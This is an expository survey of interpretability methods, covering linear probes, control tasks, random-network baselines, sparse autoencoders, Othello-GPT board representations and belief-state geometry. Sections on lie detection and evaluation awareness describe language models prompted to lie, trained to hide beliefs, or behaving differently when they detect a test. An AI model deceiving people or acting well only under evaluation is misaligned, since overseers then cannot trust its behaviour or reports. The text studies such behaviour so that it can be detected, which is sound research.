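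Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the text nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Like the robot, the network did what would have been right if its internal state had been true. Editing the internal board position in a network trained on the game Othello has a similar effect on its moves. Across 50 questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

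To check whether the direction for "ant" simply contained some of the direction for "6", Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect about 17 per cent of the network's depth earlier than exchanging the answers, which suggests that later layers worked out the number of legs from the animal. The result shows that the network can be in a false state and act on it. It does not quite meet Harding's third criterion, because the researchers introduced the error instead of correcting one of the network's own.

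To test whether the network used the signal or merely contained it, the researchers gave it short passages in languages such as Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The name of the language could be read from the activations about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. The network named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

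Across eight passages, the exchange changed the answers on nearly every trial of the first two tasks and had almost no effect on the other two. The signal was readable in all four tasks, but the network used it in only some of them. To continue in Spanish, the network must have used some information about the language, presumably from elsewhere in the activations. The experiment therefore shows only that the network did not use this signal in a task, not that it did not need the information.

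They found a related difference within probes, using another set of questions with an unspoken step. They built a probe for the intermediate concept from average activations and split it into a part that the word directions could account for and a remainder. The first part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's word directions at their original values. The remainder, though it was most of the probe, therefore had little effect on the answer except through the first part.

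The patching illusion is less of a worry here than for a direction optimised to produce the right answer, because the word directions come from a general average over texts. It also helps that a single exchange, replacing "France" with "China", changed the capital, language and continent that the network gave, since Ward asks for this kind of separation from any one behaviour. However, in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the matching answer only 76 times, and it did poorly with number words. Gurnee and colleagues say that the network may calculate with small numbers somewhere else, or that the directions for number words may not match how it stores those numbers. Only the first explanation would mean that the network does not use these signals to calculate.

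## Probes: reading a variable out of a trained network

Researchers test whether they can read a variable from a network's activations far more often than they test whether the network uses it. This is because they can train a probe with just recorded activations and a label for each, without a theory of what the rest of the network does with those activations.

Suppose a researcher wants a linear probe for whether the subject of a sentence is singular. She runs the network on a large number of sentences and records the activation h at one layer for each. The probe then computes

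score = w · h + b

probability of "singular" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

where w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the correct labels get high probabilities, and leaves the network itself alone. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for singular sentences minus the average for plural ones. Either way, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends on how far an activation lies along it.

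The usual measure of a probe's success is its accuracy on new sentences. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026), for example, fits a probe to 1,600 of 2,000 sentences, tests it on the other 400, and repeats this with different random selections. It compares the results with those of probes fitted to shuffled labels. A probe counts as successful only if its average accuracy is significantly higher than that of the shuffled-label probes, and by at least 5 per cent.

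If half the subjects are singular and the probe classifies 90 per cent of new sentences correctly, the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about whether the subject is singular or plural. A different probe might do better, so one probe's failure is only weak evidence that the activations lack the information. Success shows that a probe of that kind can recover the variable from activations on that kind of data.

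### When the probe does the work

Suppose a layer holds the bits K and X from the xor example, and somebody wants to read H, which equals K xor X. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, because no straight line separates 01 and 10 from 00 and 11. A probe with a hidden layer can classify all four, but it does this by combining K with X itself, which nothing in the network has done. By the inference criterion, the model of H is therefore in the probe.

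Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language network that computes a vector for each word in context, to predict the word's part of speech from 45 options. For a control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 labels at random, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can learn it only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

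| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The first hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so most of its capacity is unnecessary for finding parts of speech. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs and units during training, did not reliably help. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent, slightly below the 93.0 per cent it scored on the control version, where arbitrary rules replace grammar.

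The extra capacity also seemed to affect the errors. The probe with a hidden layer often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, and the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe itself combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorized its answers. High selectivity is also easy to overinterpret. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's basic word vectors through a layer with random weights, which had learned nothing about context, and the linear probe's selectivity on the output was still 20.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property.

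*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a control task. The random label depends only on the word, so an activation that identifies the word also determines the label. The paper's own probing method was the least selective of three, although a different test had suggested the opposite. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify the word. Hewitt and Liang use this to explain why the linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The word is probably harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe relies on it less.

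Some recent controls are weaker than the original. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles the labels of whole sequences among networks' inputs. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real ones scored at least 99.97. This rules out luck, but it does not measure the probe's capacity to compute the variable itself, because no probe, however large, could predict a shuffled label for a new sequence.

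### Information and ease of extraction

A language network computes its activations from the text, so by the data processing inequality they cannot carry more information about a word's part of speech than the text does. If no two texts produce the same activations, they carry exactly as much. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that every layer that loses no information about the text contains as much information about grammar as the text itself, whether or not the network has been trained.

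They added that anyone who still wants to estimate this quantity should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a less accurate one underestimates it. Researchers who prefer simple probes must therefore be interested in how easily a reader can extract the variable, and they need to define ease of extraction separately.

Xu and colleagues (2020) supplied one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let V be a set of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. The usable information that an activation h gives them about a variable Y is

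I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)

Here H_V(Y | h) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any reader in V can achieve when predicting Y from h. The loss on each prediction is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the reader gave to the true value. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss without h.

In the xor case, a linear probe can do no better than give H = 1 a probability of one half every time. Its average log loss is then 1 bit, the same as without the activations, so the usable information is zero. For probes with a hidden layer, the usable information is 1 bit. If the network's next layer computes K xor X, the mutual information between the activations and H stays at 1 bit, but the information usable by a linear probe rises from 0 to 1 bit. Because usable information can increase along a chain of computation, it is a better measure than mutual information of what a network has computed.

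Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can predict labels from activations by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels. In one version, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first batch of labels in full. Both then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to compress the next batch, repeating the process until all the labels are sent.

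Suppose there are 1,000 labels with two equally likely values. With one set of activations, the probe gives each value a probability of 0.5 for the first 100 labels, then gives every correct label a probability of 0.95. Encoding the labels takes 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. With another set, the probe needs 500 labels to reach the same accuracy, and the total is about 537 bits. The second total is larger because the probe needs more labels to learn the mapping, and the information in the mapping has to be counted, as with Putnam's rock.

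Both measures still depend on which kinds of probe one allows. The usual argument for linear probes is that the parts of a network begin by taking weighted sums of the activations they receive, so a variable that a linear probe can read is available to the next layer in one step. This is a reason to be interested in linear probes, but it does not show that the next layer computes the same weighted sums as the probe.

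### What an untrained network scores

A network with random weights scrambles its input but loses little of the information in it, so a probe can still extract a lot. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that Conneau and colleagues reached up to 80.7 per cent accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews with a linear probe on an untrained network. Reviewers use words like "dull" and "superb", the random network preserves traces of which words occurred, and the probe learns which ones are favourable. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) notes that engineers use the same effect in reservoir computing, where they leave a network random and train only the part that reads it.

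The gap between trained and untrained networks depends on the task. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3 per cent on the random layer and 97.2 on ELMo's first layer. For grammatical dependencies, where knowing a single word helps less, a comparably simple probe scored 79.9 per cent on the random layer and 89.7 on ELMo's.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment of 2009, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a great many regions without correcting for how many would pass by chance. The paper recommends a similar check for networks. Randomize the weights B times, train a probe on each random network, and compute

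p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The first test probed BERT, the language network in the amnesic probing experiment, for the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

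The third test used probes on Pythia-160m, a small language network, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The basic word vectors already accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. Passing them through randomized layers lowered the figure to about 38 per cent by the end. The trained layers did slightly better, and by the final layers the difference was highly significant. But the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which had picked up their geography in training, so the test measures only what the later layers add, not everything the network learned.

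The sentiment result is compatible with BERT having a signal for sentiment. The paper warns against a similar misreading of its results for parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares networks with recordings from human brains, calls its random networks a "matched reference" for the same reason. They show whether training adds anything to what the architecture and the fitted readout provide. Similarly, a thermostat's strip would carry information about temperature even if the rest of the thermostat were badly wired, and it is still the signal that the thermostat uses.

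Accuracy may also be too coarse a measure for comparing trained networks with random ones. Voita and Titov found that random networks did surprisingly well on accuracy, but that description length clearly separated them from trained ones. Hewitt and Liang cite an earlier experiment in which Zhang and Bowman found that the two kinds of network were almost equally useful for identifying parts of speech, but that trained networks were significantly better when the probes were given fewer examples.

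*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* responds to the objection that better methods will solve such problems without a new statistical framework. It argues that the better methods so far, including smaller probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one at a time. That seems fair, but random baselines need checking too. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) compared directions in several networks with random directions that had the same overall spread as the activations. In one Qwen network, a direction had to score above 0.92, on a scale with a maximum of 1, to beat 95 per cent of the random ones. A few enormous activations dominated the space, so almost every direction looked typical and the test could hardly detect anything.

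### Features without labels

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find variables that nobody has specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers then have a language network describe the texts in which a given direction, or feature, is active, and test whether the description predicts the feature's activity in other texts. Accurate predictions suggest that people can interpret the feature.

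Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia networks with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest network, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, though in smaller networks the random versions scored lower. Scores fell nearly to chance in another control, which replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred. High scores therefore depend on some consistency in the inputs, but a random network preserves enough of it.

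Critics blamed the scoring. A commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, an online discussion of the result, pointed out that a random network still produces features that respond to a single word, and that "active on this word" is the easiest description to check. The commenter had also found a feature that responds to a word's position in the text, and said that an autoencoder on a random network would not find it.

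Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this. In the random networks, features at every depth tended to respond mostly to one or a few words, while in the trained network, features in later layers responded to more words. They claim only that a high average score does not show that autoencoders have found something of interest in a trained network, not that autoencoders find nothing of interest there.

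Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly randomized autoencoders scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when probes were limited to a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used the features to edit the network's answers. The editing result is the most worrying, because editing is supposed to be a stricter test than reading.

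They also made artificial activations out of 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder reproduced 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that produced the data.

Repeating an autoencoder's training may help show whether its features reflect what the network learned. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), autoencoders trained on a random version of GPT-2 again got high interpretability scores, but their features did not recur when training started from different random values. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a different method that, as it should, finds few features in untrained networks. None of 175 candidates passed in two of these networks, and 11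 passed in a third.

### Truth and negation

A probe can follow a variable that is only correlated with the one it is named for, even if the probe is small and scores far higher on the trained network than on any random one. Probes for truth are the best-known example. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small networks to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes of this kind on ordinary statements and found that they did not generalize to simple negations. A probe that had learned to label "Paris is in France" as true could not be relied on to do the same for "Paris is not in Japan".

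Bürger and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Truth Is Universal*. In several networks, they found one direction that separates true statements from false ones in general, and another whose sign flips when the statement contains "not". In effect, the second tracks whether the statement would be true without the "not". Here is a simplified version with two numbers, in which the second signal is twice as strong as the first:

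"Paris is in France" (true): (1, 2)

"Paris is in Japan" (false): (−1, −2)

"Paris is not in Japan" (true): (1, −2)

"Paris is not in France" (false): (−1, 2)

If a researcher uses only the first two statements, the difference between the averages for true and false is w = (2, 4). The third statement then scores 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and the fourth scores 6, so the probe wrongly classifies the third as false and the fourth as true. With all four statements, the second signal cancels out of the averages, w becomes (2, 0), and the probe classifies every statement correctly. The network encoded the variable in both cases, but the first two statements weren't enough to distinguish it from the second signal.

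Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels. They showed it each statement and its negation, and trained it to give the pair two probabilities that added up to 1 and were far from one half. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that truth isn't the only property that exactly one of the two statements has. Being what most people would say fits nearly as well, and so do any number of artificial properties. This is a version of the problem with unrestricted mappings, except that here the training leaves open which property the probe reads.

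Including negations removes one correlated variable but leaves others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes to recognize lies by four language networks. It counts a reply as a lie if the network was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. A probe could do well on such data by detecting the instruction, so the paper also tests each probe on other kinds of lie, where data for that network exist.

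Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran a harder version of this test. Across 31 networks prompted to lie, four detection methods, two of them activation probes, worked better on more capable networks. Cooney then tested 13 networks trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, though the belief showed in their written reasoning. Both probes did much worse on these, as did a method based on the probabilities of the network's words. Only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the beliefs. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a network believes.

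### Standards for belief

What a network believes can also differ from what is true. If a network believes the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, a perfect truth probe should label the myth false, while a perfect belief probe should label it as believed. Researchers can look up whether a statement is true, but they have no list of the network's beliefs to check a belief probe against.

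Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, whose conditions of accuracy and use came up earlier, has four standards in all.

- Accuracy: the signal should usually match the truth on subjects where the network could be expected to know it.
- Coherence: its values should fit together. If a statement gets a probability of 0.9, its negation should get about 0.1, and a statement should not get less than its conjunction with another.
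- Uniformity: one way of reading the signal should work across subjects, with no new probe for geography and another for chemistry.
- Use: what the network says should depend on the signal.

The failure under negation is a failure of coherence, and a probe that works only on the topic of its training data fails uniformity. Each standard is a matter of degree. Accuracy is the oddest of the four, because a false belief is still a belief. Its main use here is to identify what the signal is about. If a signal were wrong about most things, we would have little reason to call it the network's view of those things rather than of something else.

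The standards also don't exclude every alternative to belief. A signal for what well-informed people would say is accurate, roughly coherent and uniform, and we would expect a network trained on human writing to use it. To tell this signal apart from belief, researchers need cases in which the network has evidence that well-informed people lack, which are hard to construct.

### Tests and things that look like tests

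Researchers have also trained probes to detect whether a network represents that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it worries them because a network that behaved well only during tests would still pass them. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) made each probe by subtracting the average activation in ordinary use from the average in tests. It did this at each of 80 layers for six sets of contrasting prompts, which gave 480 probes, and kept the best from each set. It then compared these with random directions and with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special symbols.

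Those comparisons omit a more obvious correlate, the prompt's format. Most of the prompts that researchers label as tests come from benchmarks, which tend to have a rigid layout, such as a question with four lettered options, while ordinary requests seldom do. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied format separately from whether the prompt was a test, as in the experiment with the green ripe apples.

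She used four sets of prompts. The first contained questions from three standard benchmarks, and the second contained user requests of similar length from conversations that people had shared online. For the third, a language network rewrote suitable requests as benchmark questions. The fourth contained informal tests, which were opening lines from a collection of dialogues that researchers use to test reasoning. She trained one probe on only the first two sets, as is usual, and another on all four. The table gives the percentage of each set that each probe classified as tests, using activations at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

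| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Informal tests | User requests | Requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sets | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four sets | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe followed the layout of the requests almost perfectly, and its results were nearly the same at all the other reported layers. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so formality was not the cue.

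Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept. The evidence is weaker here, because she tested the probe on held-out prompts from the same four sets used to train it. The opening lines of scripted dialogues may differ from real requests in many ways, and the rewritten requests still cover the subjects that users ask about. A probe that had learned to recognize the sources would therefore produce the same row of the table. Ruling this out would require testing the probe on a fifth and a sixth source not used in training. Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, so what the second probe learned does not apply to every kind of test.

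It is also unclear which of the probe's answers are wrong. The network's only evidence is the prompt, and a multiple-choice format is good evidence of a test. Suppose one prompt in ten is a test, and that 80 per cent of tests but only 2 per cent of ordinary prompts are multiple-choice. The probability that a multiple-choice prompt is a test is then 0.08/0.098, or about 82 per cent. A network that estimated this probability well would therefore produce a high estimate for requests in benchmark format, and a probe that read the estimate accurately would get the same 94.5 per cent that Devbunova counts as false positives.

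The zero for informal tests is better evidence against the usual probe, though those opening lines give a network little reason to suspect a test either. A signal for being tested should respond to any of several cues, such as layout, an artificial scenario or an explicit announcement. If we know only that a signal responds to one of these cues, we can't tell whether it represents being tested or just that cue.

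Other designs hold the layout constant. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a request for help, and the other mentions a benchmark or test. This makes it unlikely that layout determines the probe's direction. The probe may still respond to words such as "benchmark", which a network can register without inferring anything about its own situation. The prompts used to test the probe come from one collection of ordinary conversations and three benchmarks, so format and context vary together again.

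*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten linear probes, four built from contrasting prompts and six from labels made by another language network. That network reads the original network's written reasoning and marks where it mentions that it may be under test. These labels record what the original network wrote about its situation, which is closer to the intended variable than where the prompt came from. The paper then applies all ten probes to a second network, a "model organism" for awareness that does not show in the written reasoning. A probe that only detected writing about tests should do badly there.

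### What remains after the controls

These controls are fairly easy to combine. To test a probe meant to detect evaluation awareness, a researcher would start with a linear or very small probe, count the examples it needs, and give it a control task that it could solve by memorizing. The researcher would train the same probe on a hundred random copies of the network, then vary layout, length, subject and explicit mention of tests independently of the label, and hold out whole sources of prompts for the final test.

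Suppose the probe passes. Its accuracy then owes little to memorizing or to structure that any network would preserve, and it does not depend on the companions that somebody thought to vary. There may be others. The distality problem also remains, since the activations follow the cues in the prompt at least as closely as they follow the test itself. And the network may still make no use of the direction, which only an intervention can show. (Hua and colleagues, as Devbunova reports, trained a network to behave differently under test, and found a direction whose removal suppressed the difference.)

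Probes are better at showing where a variable becomes easy to read. If a linear probe fails on a trained network's early layers, succeeds on its later ones, and fails on every layer of a random network, then the trained layers have probably computed something that was not explicit in the text. Parts of speech and sentiment are poor test variables because they can often be guessed from single words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a contrasting task in which the target is not linearly readable from the words. A hidden variable that the network can estimate only by combining many inputs would qualify.

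## Networks tested for inference of a hidden state

The board in a game of Othello is a hidden state for a network that receives only a list of moves. Two players, one with black discs and the other with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

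A transcript lists only the square where each new disc is placed. In the notation used here, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns, and the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the disc on D5 lies between two black discs and turns black. If White replies at C6, the disc on D5 lies diagonally between two white discs and turns white again. It has changed colour twice, but the transcript lists only C5 and C6. Whether a move is legal also depends on the moves before it. If Black had opened at F4, White could not have played C6, because a disc there would have trapped nothing.

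To work out the colour of D5, a network therefore has to combine moves from different points in the game, as the inference criterion requires. Telling which squares are empty is much easier, since a square stays occupied once it appears in the list.

### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in games of Othello. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The network received each square as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication of which squares were neighbours. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the version trained on championship games and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

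Memorizing games cannot explain why the network makes so few illegal predictions. Li and colleagues trained another version on data that excluded every game opening at C5, a quarter of all possible games, and its predictions were still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained probes to classify every square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest percentage of errors in any layer.

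| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random legal games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The larger probe helped a lot with the trained networks but hardly at all with the random one. If the probe itself had been computing the captures, the larger one should have helped somewhat with the random network too, since that network's activations also preserve information about the moves.

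To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for it changed to a different state. They then took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 positions, which no legal game can reach and which therefore could not have appeared in training, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

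Editing a single layer was unlikely to be enough. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the next layer changed the disc back, so they repeated the edit in every layer from a chosen point onwards. Presumably the later layers were still using information about the original moves. The patching illusion is less of a concern here, because Li and colleagues adjusted the activations to change the probe's output, not to produce particular moves.

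### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had done poorly because they were trained on the wrong variable, the colour of each disc. The poor results had suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. A linear probe trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with only 75 per cent for a linear probe for black and white on the same network.

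The black/white and "mine"/"yours" descriptions contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, so its colour is the xor of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute from those two variables. The "mine"/"yours" description also suits the task better, because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

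Nanda and colleagues' untrained baseline is less convincing than Li and colleagues' because its linear probe may have been badly fitted. The probe, applied to a random network, was right at most 37 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing the square's most common state at that point in the game would have been right 61.8 per cent of the time.

The edits are stronger evidence. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the earlier method did. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

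The network did not always seem to need the whole board, however. From about the middle of the game, its legal moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in a game, most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the board in the second half of the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, or that it first makes a rough prediction and then refines it with the board in later layers.

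The finding seems to hold for more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language networks on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2. They report that unsupervised matching of the networks' features to the board was up to 99 per cent accurate, and that different networks learned highly similar features.

### Many local rules

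Researchers who later reverse-engineered Othello-GPT found that its computation looked less like a single procedure. One rule they traced applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4, at the edge of the board, and B4 and C4 are already occupied. The network then shifts its signals for B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who has just moved. This is often right, because a disc at the edge tends to capture the ones next to it, and later layers usually correct it when it is wrong.

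The network also seemed to get from the board to the legal moves through local checks. In all, 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line make some move legal. The researchers found 610 units that each signalled, almost perfectly, the presence of one of a small group of these arrangements. Switching off such a unit in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by about 1.5 percentage points on average and had almost no effect on other moves. They concluded that the network probably used a set of independent rules, though they could not rule out that it also used a more compact procedure.

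A bag of rules may still be a model. A network with eight layers cannot replay sixty moves one after another, as a person with a board would, so it has to do much of the work in parallel. A circuit that adds long numbers in a fixed number of steps has the same constraint, and looks like a mass of unrelated checks even though it adds correctly. Kennaway's definition also concerns how the signals relate to one another, not how the system produces them.

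It matters more whether the rules work out the legal moves from signals for the board. Rules could instead go directly from combinations of past moves to the next legal move, without any signal for the colour of D5. An experimenter could not change the colour of one disc in such a network, because it would have no signal for that colour. In Othello-GPT, changing the signal for one disc changes the predicted legal moves in the right way, even on impossible boards. The rules therefore compute and use a model of the position, at least for part of the game.

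They are less clearly a model of how the game works. The rule of capture is the same everywhere on the board, but the network may have learned it separately for each square. Leaving out the games that opened at C5 did not test this, since the same local arrangements occur in other games. A better test would be to leave every capture along a particular line out of training and check whether the network could still handle those captures. If it could, its rules for different squares would share something that came from the game and not just from repeated examples of each arrangement.

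### A posterior over hidden states

The moves in Othello determine the board exactly, so a perfect predictor of legal moves would not need probabilities. An observer of a hidden Markov process usually needs them. Such a process moves between hidden states at random and produces a visible symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give an example with three states. The process produces a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin toss, and repeats this forever. Call the states before these three steps Z, N and C, for zero, one and coin. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, there are two possibilities:

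the process was in N and is now in C: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3

the process was in C and is now in Z: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

Dividing by the total, 1/2, gives a posterior of 2/3 for C and 1/3 for Z. If the next symbol is 0, the process has moved either from C to Z (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) or from Z to N (1/3 × 1 = 1/3), so Z and N now have a probability of 1/2 each.

Another observer sees 0 and then 1. Only a process that started in Z can produce this, so it must now be in C. Both observers think that the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the second observer is certain that the symbol after that will be 0, while the first gives this a probability of 1/4. The posterior therefore contains information that the probabilities of the next symbol do not.

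A network trained only to predict the next symbol might still keep this information, because later predictions will depend on it. Wentworth's regulator has to store a posterior for a similar reason. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem that a recurrent network must keep the information if it predicts as well as possible. For transformers, where later positions can use information from earlier ones, they had only a hypothesis.

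### The predicted shape

A posterior over three states consists of three numbers that add up to 1, so one can plot it as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. For Mess3, a process with three states and three symbols, the posteriors form a fractal of triangles within triangles. Shai and colleagues could calculate this fractal before they looked at any network.

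They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of symbols from this process, without showing it the states. For each possible sequence of up to ten symbols, they recorded the final layer's activation a, which has 64 numbers, and calculated the true posterior b. They then fitted a linear regression

b ≈ W a + c

and plotted the results. The fractal appeared, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The regression has only 3 × 64 + 3 = 195 adjustable numbers, and there are 88,572 sequences of one to ten symbols, so it could not have memorized the answers.

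Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The pattern was absent early in training and emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled which posterior belonged to which sequence, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so a regression could not find the shape in just any set of activations.

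These controls rule out an accidental fractal, but they do not show that the network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next symbol. In Mess3, different posteriors give different probabilities for the next symbol, and distances between posteriors closely match distances between those probabilities. A network that represented only those probabilities could therefore have produced much the same picture.

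The second experiment addresses this with a process called RRXOR, which produces two random bits, then their xor, and repeats. It has five hidden states and 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. If the activations contained only those probabilities, a regression would have to put such posteriors at the same point. The regression separated them, and distances between the recovered points agreed closely with distances between the true posteriors (R² = 0.95) and much less well with distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31).

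The comparison of these two figures is not entirely fair. Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to the posteriors, so the recovered points would naturally resemble the posteriors more than anything else. The good fit still shows that the activations distinguish posteriors that have the same next-symbol probabilities.

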